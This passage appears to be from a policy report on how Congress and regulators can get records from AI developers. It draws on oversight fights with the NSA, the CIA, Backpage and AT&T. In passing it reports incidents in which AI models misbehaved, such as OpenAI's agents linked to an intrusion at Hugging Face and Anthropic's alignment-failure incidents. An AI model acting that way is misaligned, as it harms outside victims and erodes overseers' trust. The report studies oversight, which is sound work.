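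A few members of Congress had known about the programme for four years. On 25 October 2001 White House officials and Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, counted about 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007. Seventeen took place before the Times story and the other 32 in the thirteen months after it, so briefings became about seven times as frequent once the programme was public.

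The law probably did not allow the administration to leave the rest of both committees uninformed. The exception that allows informing only congressional leaders applies to covert action, whereas intercepting communications normally counts as intelligence collection.

Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003 and had his first briefing on 17 July. That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that the activities he had been told about "raise profound oversight issues". In the letter, quoted by Media Matters (2006), he said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that the security rules kept him from consulting either. According to Talking Points Memo, he could not discuss the briefing even with other members of his committee. The Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* explains that he wrote the letter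 by hand because he could not show it to a typist, and that he kept a sealed copy.

These rules took away most of what a vice chairman can do. Ordinarily he could ask the committee's lawyers whether a programme was legal, press for a hearing or propose cutting the programme's budget, but each of these involves telling somebody else about it.

The agencies answer that members of Congress knew and did not object. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress ever suggested stopping the programme in any of the briefings. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired Rockefeller's committee, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply worried. In a statement released with the letter, Rockefeller had said that the administration never gave the members it briefed a chance to approve or disapprove.

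Roberts had a point. Rockefeller released the letter only after the Times story, 29 months after writing it, and a determined vice chairman could have complained again in the meantime. But Hayden's statement is weak evidence that Congress approved, because Rockefeller had written that he could not evaluate the programme, and someone who cannot evaluate a programme is unlikely to demand that it end.

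The Justice Department's experience suggests that a senator without a lawyer had little chance of finding mistakes in the programme's legal analysis, since even a specialist working alone made them. Until May 2003 a single lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, assessed whether the programme was legal. His superior did not know about the programme. When two other lawyers took over the work, they found that Yoo had left out a section of the surveillance law on wartime and had described some of the activities inaccurately. Their objections led to a confrontation in March 2004 in which several senior officials nearly resigned, and the White House agreed to change the programme. The department's inspector general concluded that letting in so few people had prevented an adequate legal review.

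During that confrontation the White House called in the full Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later said the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue. Three Democrats who attended, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied it, and there was no agreed written record to settle the matter.

After the Times story, legislators without special access also began to ask questions. In June 2006 the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2006) protested to Cheney that the administration was denigrating Congress's constitutional authority. A year later, under Democratic control, the committee subpoenaed the administration's legal arguments. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to review the whole programme.

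The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents, but Yoo, former attorney general John Ashcroft, former CIA director George Tenet and two senior White House officials declined to be interviewed or did not respond. As a result, the Justice Department's inspector general could not establish exactly what Yoo had discussed with the White House.

### The CIA's secret prisons

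From 2002 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and subjected some of them to waterboarding, long sleep deprivation and other brutal treatment. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the agency first briefed the committee's leaders on these techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information. The CIA did not respond, and noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January.

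The committee's other members heard about the techniques on 6 September 2006, hours before Bush announced the programme publicly. By then 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody. Once the full committee knew, Congress acted fairly quickly, passing a bill in February 2008 to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the army's field manual, though Bush vetoed it.

In partial defence, the CIA said in its response to the study that the White House had dictated who in Congress could know, although it admitted to being "comfortable" with that decision. The committee's Republican minority also disputed the finding that the agency had impeded Congress. But the CIA also kept the information from its own inspector general until after a prisoner had died. Its records suggest that nobody at the agency briefed the president on the specific techniques before April 2006, although Bush wrote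 in his memoir that he had approved them in 2002.

The CIA's destruction of videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations led to the full investigation. The New York Times reported in December 2007 that the agency had destroyed the tapes two years earlier. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the committee this had been acceptable partly because Congress had never asked for the tapes, but the committee had not known they existed. CIA emails later showed that the agency destroyed them shortly after its lawyers raised the concern that Congress might learn of them, according to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (Feinstein, 2014). Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, chaired the committee from 2009.

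Hayden said the written cables from the prisons represented the tapes more than adequately, and he offered to let the committee read them. Two of Rockefeller's aides spent months of nights and weekends reading them. In 2006 Hayden had presented the interrogation techniques as minimally harmful, mentioning a "tummy slap", but the cables described 17 days of nonstop interrogation and abuse of one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. In March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 to investigate the whole programme.

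### A reading room run by the CIA

The committee wanted the CIA to send the records to its offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. The CIA insisted that committee staff read them at a building it leased in northern Virginia, on computers it owned and ran.

The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) gives the agency's side. The committee had threatened to subpoena unredacted documents containing officers' real names, intelligence from foreign governments and the locations of the prisons. To avoid a long court fight, the CIA gave the committee full access to millions of its most sensitive records, on the condition that committee staff sign nondisclosure agreements and keep their notes in the reading room. In return, the staff would have a search tool, a printer and a walled-off drive for their own work.

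The CIA gave the committee much more access than most overseers ever get. It eventually supplied over six million pages, and it deserves credit for being willing to show unredacted originals. But the records came without an index, and outside contractors first read every page several times to remove anything irrelevant or possibly privileged. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, called the result a "document dump". The committee's Republicans, who had withdrawn from the investigation in 2009, cited a CIA estimate that put the cost to taxpayers at more than $40 million.

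In May 2010 the committee's staff noticed that documents they had been able to read were gone. CIA personnel denied removing them, then blamed the computer contractors, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. Feinstein learned that the agency had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May, and the CIA apologised.

The CIA's board put the total at 926 documents and attributed their removal to a clerical error. Someone had released the documents before officials checked them for executive privilege, a president's claim to keep some communications confidential. The White House then reviewed them, and the CIA returned most. The mistake may well have been innocent, but the agency had still taken back evidence from the people investigating it without telling them, and it could do this easily because it controlled the computers.

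The committee never interviewed the CIA's officers about the programme. A criminal investigation was under way, so witnesses would have risked prosecution, and the CIA would not order them to cooperate. The committee relied instead on interviews that the agency's inspector general and oral historians had already conducted. One fair criticism is that the officers had no chance to explain particular documents in person, although the CIA later sent a long written response.

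### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010 the committee's staff found drafts of what became known as the Panetta Review, after Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director. CIA employees had written it to summarise the records going to the committee, and according to Feinstein it acknowledged significant wrongdoing. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the committee's side of the network.

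The CIA's internal review became important in June 2013, when the agency formally disputed parts of the committee's study. Feinstein said the agency was denying things that its own review had accepted. Her staff blacked out names and prison locations in a printed portion of the review, then took it to a safe in a Senate office building. They bypassed the agreed procedure, which required CIA reviewers to check documents before they left the reading room. This gave the agency a legitimate complaint, but the staff had good reason to fear that the document would otherwise disappear.

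Feinstein asked for the final version late that year. The CIA refused in January 2014, saying the document was part of its internal deliberations. Agency lawyers had begun to suspect that her staff already had a copy.

Between 9 and 12 January, technical staff searched the committee majority's drive three times at the lawyers' direction and found the review there. John Brennan, CIA director since 2013, ordered a halt on 14 January. He told Feinstein about the search the next day and proposed a joint investigation, which the committee declined. Despite his order, the CIA's Office of Security ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them.

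The agency's acting general counsel then reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possibly breaking into a restricted part of the network. He had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the secret prisons, and the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times. Feinstein saw the referral as a possible attempt to intimidate her staff. An executive order requires intelligence agencies to report suspected crimes, but he had an obvious conflict of interest and should have left the decision to a colleague.

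In July the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three technicians) had improperly accessed the Senate Intelligence Committee's drives. It also found that the technicians had not been candid when investigators first interviewed them, and that the accusation against the Senate staff had no factual basis. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

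Brennan asked a board of three CIA officers and two outsiders, including former senator Evan Bayh, to decide whether to punish the five. In December it recommended no discipline. The board argued that nobody had signed a final agreement about access, that staff clicked through a warning about monitoring each time they logged in, and that the CIA had often searched the committee's side for documents, sometimes at the staff's request. It found that the agency had wrongly read five emails, none about substantive matters. Monitoring had also caught misconduct by the committee's staff. One aide had left the team after an incident in late 2009, and another had tried to get around a block on printing.

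The board's account makes the first searches easier to understand, because the CIA had a duty to protect its secrets and checking whether a file was on the wrong drive was routine. But the CIA also read the overseers' emails, which the board itself called inappropriate. The board's point about the missing agreement is also weaker than it looks. In a June 2009 letter, the committee asked that only technical personnel have access to its drive and that they share nothing from it. Panetta replied that staff would also need access to load and redact documents, but he did not claim a right to investigate the committee.

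Feinstein sent Brennan twelve questions about the search on 23 January. She had received no answers when she made the dispute public in March, and the full committee had to vote to ask again.

### What the committee could not read or publish

The White House held back about 9,400 other documents without formally invoking executive privilege, according to The National Memo's *Despite Vows Of Help, White House Withholds Thousands Of Documents*. The committee had known about them since 2009. They were few compared with six million pages, but the committee could not judge their importance. A formal claim of privilege would at least have given it a decision to contest.

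Publishing the study's summary took another long negotiation. The committee approved the study 9–6 in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to release the summary. The White House then involved the CIA in deciding what the public could read about the CIA's own conduct. The version returned in August left 85% of the text readable. Feinstein refused to publish it, saying readers could not follow the evidence for the findings. The two sides worked through more than 400 of the committee's requests, and by December over 93% was readable.

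The last eight percentage points took four months, and the committee could hold out for them because it controlled when its report was published. An embedded evaluator has less bargaining power if the developer can both redact the evaluator's report and end its access. Some of the administration's concerns were legitimate, such as the safety of American staff overseas when the committee's report came out.

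The full study, about 6,700 pages, remained classified. After Republicans won the Senate, some on the committee tried to have it destroyed. The Intercept's *Obama Will Preserve Senate Torture Report in His Presidential Library* (2016) reported that President Obama kept a copy among his presidential papers. The Independent reported that the CIA inspector general's office lost its own copy. An overseer's report can apparently be as vulnerable as the evidence behind it, especially when control of Congress changes.

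### The Iran-Contra affair

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. White House staff passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from helping. When Reagan approved the sales in writing in January 1986, he instructed the CIA's director not to tell Congress's intelligence committees. The committees learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

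The law already required "timely" notice, but the Justice Department argued that this word left the timing almost entirely to the president. This was a poor reading of a law meant to keep Congress informed, but the wording made it possible.

White House staff shredded many records as the story came out. Investigators still recovered deleted messages from the backups of an internal email system, and the messages showed much of what the staff had been doing.

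Besides tightening the rules on notification, Congress gave the CIA an inspector general who needs Senate confirmation and must report regularly to the intelligence committees. The previous inspector general had answered only to the agency's director, and his inquiry into the affair had been weak. David Buckley held the new post when he investigated the search of the Senate's computers in 2014. Without the reform, the committee might have had only its own account of the search to set against the CIA's.

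### Which remedies would work on an AI developer

| What helped overseers | How it helped | Closest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports | Exposed the arms sales, the surveillance programme and the destroyed tapes | Already available; victims and outside researchers can also expose an incident |
| Original records | The cables contradicted what the CIA's director had told the committee | A subpoena, the developer's consent or, in Europe, a request from the AI Office |
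| Independent staff | A small team of Senate aides read the CIA's records for years | Technical staff for committees; outside evaluators |
| Inspectors general | Investigated from inside and recorded interviews that the Senate later used | None that Congress created; a developer's own safety committee or an embedded evaluator |
| Control of money | Lets Congress refuse to fund an activity | Conditions in government contracts |
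| Control of appointments | Lets senators delay a nominee until they get an answer | None over executives; some over the officials who regulate them |

The Senate's power to confirm appointees can get evidence released quickly. In February 2013, while the Senate was considering John Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA, the Obama administration let the intelligence committees read legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad that senators had been requesting for some time. The Senate does not confirm the heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. It could put similar pressure on a nominee to lead an AI regulator, but it would get only the evidence the regulator had.

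Congress has a little more influence through money. It could forbid agencies to buy models from a developer that refuses to show a committee its incident records. A company that sells mostly to businesses and consumers might accept the loss, so this would be much weaker than Congress's control over an agency's whole budget.

Of the remedies that AI developers lack, an inspector general would be the most useful. The law could require each large developer to employ one, with a right to see every internal record, a duty to report serious problems to a regulator, and protection from dismissal by the chief executive. This would not guarantee independence. In 2005 the CIA's director asked its inspector general to finish his existing reviews of the detention programme before starting new ones, and in 2007 the director's successor, Hayden, ordered a review of the inspector general's own office. But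 an employee with legal protection would be harder to remove than METR, whose access depends on each company's agreement.

Secure reading rooms, where overseers read logs on a developer's premises, reduce the risk of theft. But the Senate's experience suggests they may also let the developer watch what overseers search for, read their notes and take documents back. METR's staff at Anthropic already work on company equipment. There is no public sign that Anthropic has misused this arrangement, and it may need to monitor its network to catch intruders.

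A committee should settle the terms in a signed agreement before it reads anything. Its staff should keep their notes on computers that the developer does not run. The developer should have to give notice and a reason before withdrawing a document. The agreement should specify who investigates a suspected breach, so that neither side investigates the other. It should also give staff a dependable way to take copies of important records to the committee's own offices. Much of the trouble over the Panetta Review arose because staff had no such way to do this.

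If a developer briefs only a few legislators, those legislators should be able to bring a lawyer and a technical specialist. Both sides should keep a written record of what the developer disclosed and what the legislators objected to. Otherwise, a developer could mention a dangerous model to a committee chair in passing and later claim that Congress knew about it.

The duty to preserve records has to begin before anyone requests them. Hayden could say that Congress had never asked for the tapes, and a developer that routinely deletes its logs could say that nobody had asked for the logs of an incident unknown to outsiders. The letter from Iowa and fourteen other states addressed this problem for the July intrusion, but only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

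Overseers of AI have one advantage over the CIA's overseers, which is that outside victims can sometimes report what happened. Hugging Face could announce that someone had broken into its systems, whereas the people in the CIA's prisons could not tell Congress what was happening to them. But victims have to notice the intrusion first, and at least two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents did not. When a model misbehaves only inside the company, there is no outside victim, and overseers would probably hear of it only from the developer, an evaluator or an employee willing to speak up.

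## Which privileges can defeat a demand for records

Casar's letters had no legal force, so OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold their logs without giving a legal reason. They will need one if a committee subpoenas the logs in 2027. Which objections they can raise depends on who demands the records. Congress can override some objections that would stop a regulator, while a regulator must stay within its statutory powers and respect the confidentiality of legal advice.

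### Objections to a congressional subpoena

A developer's lawyer would probably first challenge the committee's purpose. Congress may demand information only on subjects where it could pass a law, and it cannot hold an inquiry merely to expose someone. The request must also be relevant to the inquiry. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a union organiser's contempt conviction because a House committee had never made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry.

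This objection is unlikely to protect incident logs. Members of both parties have introduced bills on AI safety, so a committee can easily name a possible law that the logs would help it consider. It might have more trouble justifying a demand like Alabama's to identify everyone who raised a safety concern, although a bill to protect whistleblowers could make that information relevant. A committee can avoid most of this argument by writing down which possible law each request relates to.

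The lawyer might then cite *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), but a developer can't use the test from that case to protect its own records. Three House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's financial records from his accounting firm, Mazars, and from two banks. The Supreme Court told judges to ask whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had shown a legislative purpose, and how much the demand would burden the president. The Court designed this test for a president's personal papers because Congress and the president are rival branches of government.

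Trade secrecy, one of the developers' usual reasons for redaction, doesn't defeat a demand from Congress either. In the 1970s Ashland Oil gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimates of its natural gas reserves, then sued to stop the agency from passing them to a House subcommittee chaired by Representative John Moss. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company in *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976). The law forbade the FTC to make trade secrets public, but the court found that Ashland had not shown that giving them to Congress would make them public. The same court ruled similarly in *Exxon v. FTC* (1978) and presumed that committees would handle such material responsibly. A developer can still ask a committee to read its secrets in a closed session, but the committee doesn't have to agree.

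Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, is harder for a committee to dismiss. Congress has long maintained that judges created this privilege for courts and that each chamber can decide whether to honour it. Lawyers object that clients will not be frank with them if Congress can read what they said. The Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep this privilege. The remark helps companies, but the Court's decision did not depend on it, so Congress can argue that it isn't binding.

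Attorney-client privilege would cover little of what overseers most want. It protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. Software records transcripts, test scores and monitoring data whether or not anyone intends to consult a lawyer, so emailing them to a lawyer later does not make them privileged. But the minutes of a release decision may include a lawyer's advice, which the company could reasonably remove.

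Individual managers can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. Companies have no such right, so OpenAI could not invoke it to withhold logs, even if an executive did so to avoid questions about them.

### Backpage's resistance to the Senate

The Senate's case against Backpage illustrates how these objections work, because the company raised nearly all of them. Backpage ran a classified ads website with a section for adult services, and senators suspected that sex traffickers were using it to sell children. In April 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked how the company screened its ads. Backpage sent its general counsel for an interview, but she left several important questions unanswered.

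In July the subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage for 41 categories of records. Backpage replied that the whole demand violated the First Amendment right to free speech. In October the subcommittee issued a new subpoena to Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for eight categories.

Backpage then sent more than 16,800 pages, but 16,300 of them were its responses to law enforcement subpoenas. According to Judge Collyer's 2016 opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, it supplied only 65 pages for the three requests central to the inquiry, and 21 of those were already public. It was preparing millions more pages of the law enforcement material when the subcommittee told it to stop. An AI developer with a huge archive of transcripts could easily do something similar, so a committee should state which records it wants to receive first.

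The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue Ferrer, and Collyer ordered him to comply that August. She found a valid legislative purpose and refused to examine the senators' motives. She also rejected the claim that having to search for documents would violate anyone's freedom of speech. When Backpage objected that it would have to review hundreds of employees' emails, she answered, "So be it". A developer might argue that its choices about a model's behaviour are protected speech, as Backpage did about its editing of advertisements. On Collyer's reasoning, the developer would still have to find the records and list any it withheld.

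Three courts refused to suspend Collyer's order. On 13 September, fourteen months after the first subpoena, Ferrer produced about 110,000 pages. He also asked Collyer, for the first time, to let him withhold some of the remaining documents under attorney-client privilege. He had mentioned the privilege to the subcommittee the previous November but had never supplied a list of the documents it covered. Collyer ruled that he had waited too long, but the appeals court let him withhold them while it considered the case.

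The D.C. Circuit never decided whether Ferrer was entitled to withhold the records. The subcommittee published its final report in January 2017 and no longer wanted them, so Judge Tatel dismissed the appeal and cancelled Collyer's orders in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer* (2017). Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege* (2017) concluded that this "effectively wipes the slate clean". Other judges may find Collyer's reasoning on free speech persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

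Ferrer also wanted the court to make the subcommittee return or destroy the documents he had already handed over. Tatel held that the separation of powers prevented this. The court also could not stop the subcommittee from publishing the documents as part of its legislative work. A company that wants a ruling on its objections has to withhold the records and risk contempt, because a court can do almost nothing for it once it complies. OpenAI or Anthropic should therefore settle any confidentiality terms before a committee receives a transcript.

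The same rule protects material that reaches Congress without permission. In an earlier case, which Tatel relied on, a paralegal stole documents from a law firm representing the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and they reached a House subcommittee. The firm could not use a subpoena to get them back. If an employee gave an AI developer's logs to a committee, the developer might be able to sue or dismiss the employee, depending on whistleblower law, but it could not recover the logs.

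Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said all three had violated its procedures. That may be true, but the firings could discourage employees from speaking even to an overseer who is legally entitled to hear from them.

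### Enforcing a subpoena

Congress has three ways to deal with someone who defies it.

| Method | Who acts | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suit | A federal court orders compliance | The Senate's suit against Ferrer | Under six months from filing to the main delivery of documents |
| Criminal contempt | The Justice Department prosecutes after a vote of the House or Senate | Steve Bannon, who defied the House inquiry into the January 2021 attack on the Capitol | Nine months from the House's vote to a jury's guilty verdict |
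| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate detains the person itself | William MacCracken, a lawyer who let clients remove papers that the Senate had subpoenaed in 1934 | About a year until the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to punish him |

A civil suit is the most useful of these for getting logs, because the court orders the company to produce them. A 1978 statute lets the Senate bring such suits against private parties. The House has no equivalent statute and has relied on the federal courts' general jurisdiction. Its best-known suits have been against executive officials, and some took years. The House sued in 2012 for Justice Department records on Fast and Furious, a failed operation against gun smugglers, and settled in 2019.

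Criminal contempt punishes defiance but does not produce the records. It also depends on federal prosecutors, who may not want to help a Congress controlled by the other party. Bannon went to prison in July 2024, eighteen months after the committee that wanted his testimony disbanded.

Congress could use inherent contempt to bypass the prosecutors, but Garvey (2019) calls it "long-dormant" in *Congressional Subpoenas*. In July 2024, the House voted 210 to 204 against reviving it to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

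Delay helps a company more against the House than against the Senate, which continues from one Congress to the next. A House subpoena expires when that Congress ends, so a developer that received one in spring 2027 could try to hold out until January 2029. OpenAI may have particular reason to worry about the Senate subcommittee that pursued Backpage, because Blumenthal has been its senior Democrat and would ordinarily be in line to lead it in January.

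Few companies are likely to resist for as long as Backpage did. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) explains that most companies cannot endure the bad publicity of a contempt proceeding. This probably applies to developers that market their models as trustworthy. They are more likely to comply slowly and bargain over what the committee sees.

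### United States v. AT&T

A 1976 dispute over wiretaps is a good model for such bargaining. John Moss's subcommittee was investigating warrantless wiretaps that the government had placed in the name of national security. The FBI needed AT&T's lines for the taps, and since 1969 it had sent the company a letter identifying each target line. On 22 June the chairman of the full House committee issued a subpoena for the letters, and AT&T was ready to comply.

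President Ford's administration feared that a complete set of letters would show foreign governments which of their diplomats and agents the FBI was monitoring, and therefore which it had missed. The administration offered the subcommittee the memoranda that the attorney general had used to approve the taps. The memoranda explained the purpose of each tap, so they were more informative than the letters, which mostly contained numbers. The FBI would replace a target's name with a general description such as "Middle Eastern diplomat".

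The two sides came close to a deal. They chose 1972 and 1975 as sample years. The subcommittee would see nearly complete memoranda on domestic taps and edited ones on foreign taps. But the subcommittee also wanted three of its staff, all with security clearances, to compare some of the edited memoranda with the originals. Two of the three had worked for the FBI or CIA.

The White House refused. It offered to let Moss inspect the originals without his staff, and then to have the attorney general check any description the subcommittee questioned, with a final appeal to Ford. Moss declined because the administration would have been checking its own work. On 21 July Ford's counsel, Buchen, presented him with the option of claiming executive privilege and suing to stop AT&T, in *Assertion of Executive Privilege by You* (1976). The next day Ford told the company not to comply, and the Justice Department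 sued to prevent it from complying. A district judge ruled for the administration within about a week.

The appeals court in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* was reluctant to rule for either side. Judge Leventhal (1976) thought a compromise was more likely to meet both sides' needs, so he sent them back to negotiate. He observed that edited memoranda would serve Congress better than the letters, if someone could verify them, and he found some merit in the subcommittee's refusal to take the administration's word. In the meantime, he kept the ban on delivering the foreign letters but lifted it for the domestic ones because nobody had shown that those were dangerous.

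The negotiations narrowed the gap without closing it, so Leventhal (1977) set out a procedure himself:

- The subcommittee's staff would pick ten unedited memoranda at random from the two years and compare them with the edited versions.
- The attorney general could substitute another memorandum for an especially sensitive one, but only after satisfying the district judge in private that the edited version was fair and the substitution necessary.
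- If the comparison revealed cheating, the court would reconsider how much the subcommittee needed to see.

During the negotiations, the Justice Department widened its definition of a foreign target to include people whom foreign governments were trying to recruit. This would have moved some wiretaps into the category that Congress saw only in edited form. Leventhal told the department to identify the disputed cases instead of reclassifying them on its own.

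The subcommittee had objected that ten of the 217 memoranda on foreign taps were too few, and had asked for a quarter of them. Arithmetic supports the objection, because a random sample of ten could expose widespread dishonesty but easily miss a few serious cases. If the FBI had edited 22 of the 217 misleadingly, a sample of ten would have had about a 67% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 54 would almost certainly have included one. If only four had been misleading, the chances would have been about 17% with ten memoranda and 68% with 54.

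### Using the AT&T method for transcripts

A committee and an AI developer could adapt this procedure with few changes. The developer would list its model runs for an agreed period, with the date, model and type of test for each. It would then supply edited transcripts that replaced a password with "a victim's password", or attack code with a short description of what it did. Committee staff would choose some of these transcripts and read the originals at the developer's offices. A retired judge or another neutral person could settle disputes about the editing.

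The committee and the developer should agree on what counts as an incident before the developer starts sorting transcripts. For example, Anthropic's distinction between operational failures and alignment failures should not determine which transcripts a committee can see.

A random sample would help check whether the developer had edited fairly, but it would be unlikely to catch rare misconduct. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, so ten runs chosen at random would almost certainly have contained none of them. Staff should therefore also be able to choose specific transcripts, such as those from the hours around a security alert.

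The AT&T procedure is better suited to negotiation than to court. Leventhal was weighing the powers of two branches of government, and a private developer has no comparable power. In a suit under the Senate's statute, a judge may not be able to impose such terms, because Collyer read the statute as letting a court enforce a subpoena or decline to, but not modify it. A developer that wants sampling and editing would do better to propose them before it ends up in court.

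The AT&T dispute could also recur almost exactly. The White House's cyber office has withheld 28 messages to AI companies that specified which trusted partners could use a model early. The companies presumably still have those messages, so a committee could subpoena them instead of the White House. If the administration sued to stop the companies from complying, a court would again have to reconcile two branches of government. AT&T's case took sixteen months to get from the subpoena to Leventhal's procedure.

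### Constitutional objections to a regulator

A regulator's demand must fall within the statute that authorizes it. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI relies on a consumer-protection law. According to The Next Web, the subpoena contains no contempt clause and states no penalty. If OpenAI refused to comply, the state would presumably have to ask a court to enforce it.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gives a company only modest protection against a demand for documents. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency must have authority to conduct its inquiry, the demand must not be too vague, and the records must be reasonably relevant. Alabama's broad request for records on the July intrusion might fail this test, but a judge could narrow it without rejecting the whole subpoena.

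Inspecting a company's premises is more intrusive than demanding its records. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business refused to admit them. They could get one without evidence of a violation, for example by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development has probably had too little regulation to qualify. A law giving officials access to a developer's systems should let the company object to a judge first, or require a warrant for surprise visits.

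Developers have a better First Amendment argument against laws that make them write something new than against demands for existing records. A California law required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the reports to the attorney general on request. The reports would have been confidential, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

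A developer could use this decision to challenge SB 53, which requires summaries of catastrophic risk in California. The state could answer that developers already assess these risks for their own purposes, and that the dangers come from their product, not from what other people post online. This seems a good answer, though a judge who followed *NetChoice* closely might reject it. A requirement to report an incident's date and a short factual description is easier to defend, because courts are more lenient towards requirements to disclose facts about a commercial product. A demand for an existing transcript is easier still to defend, since the company doesn't have to express any view.

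### Waiver and public records

Regulators generally have to respect attorney-client privilege. A company might still want to show an agency a privileged report, perhaps to prove that it investigated an incident properly. But its lawyers would usually advise against this, because sharing a privileged document with one outsider normally waives the privilege against everyone else.

The telecommunications company Qwest gave the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 220,000 pages of privileged material under confidentiality agreements meant to preserve the privilege. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that Qwest had lost the privilege anyway, so shareholders suing the company could demand the same pages. The Eighth Circuit, which covers several midwestern states, had accepted the idea of a limited waiver in 1978, which lets a company share privileged material with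 the government and still withhold it from others. Most other appeals courts have rejected that idea, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

OpenAI has good reason to worry about private plaintiffs. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the advocacy group suing the company considers it responsible for its agents' conduct. Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had also sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organisations. Some of those organisations may have suffered losses, and a privileged report that OpenAI gave to Alabama could help them recover money. Under the usual rule, a company that is more open with an official may also help its opponents in court.

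Congress has fixed this problem for banks. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged material to its regulator during supervision can still claim the privilege against everyone else. The law originally covered federal, state and foreign bank supervisors. Congress did not add the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when it created the agency in 2010, and banks worried about sharing documents with it until Congress added it in 2012. An AI law could include a similar clause, but it should name every overseer that might receive the material, including state attorneys general and licensed auditors.

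Such a clause would leave plaintiffs no worse off than they are now. They could still demand the transcripts and question the engineers. They would lose only the chance to obtain legal advice that, without the clause, the company might not have shown to anyone.

Another worry is that a journalist or competitor could ask the agency for records that are not privileged. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure, and the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court ruled for the shops' trade association against a South Dakota newspaper that had requested figures on food stamp spending at individual shops. Information now qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company no longer has to show that publication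 would cause it substantial competitive harm.

This should protect most of a developer's unpublished evidence held by federal agencies, at least if the agency promises confidentiality when it collects the records. It might protect too much, since a count of incidents could qualify as confidential simply because the developer had never published one. Congress can prevent this by specifying in the reporting law which facts an agency must publish. It should do so before developers submit anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a government that promises to keep trade secrets and then reveals them may owe their owner compensation.

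State public-records laws have their own exemptions, which federal law does not control. A developer that answers subpoenas from several states has to check each state's rules.

European rules protect less legal advice. In competition investigations, the European Commission has to respect the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers only if those lawyers are independent and qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The EU's highest court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers aren't protected. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, which is plausible but unsettled, the Commission could demand an email to OpenAI's in-house lawyers that Alabama could not.

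### Privilege over incident investigations in 2026

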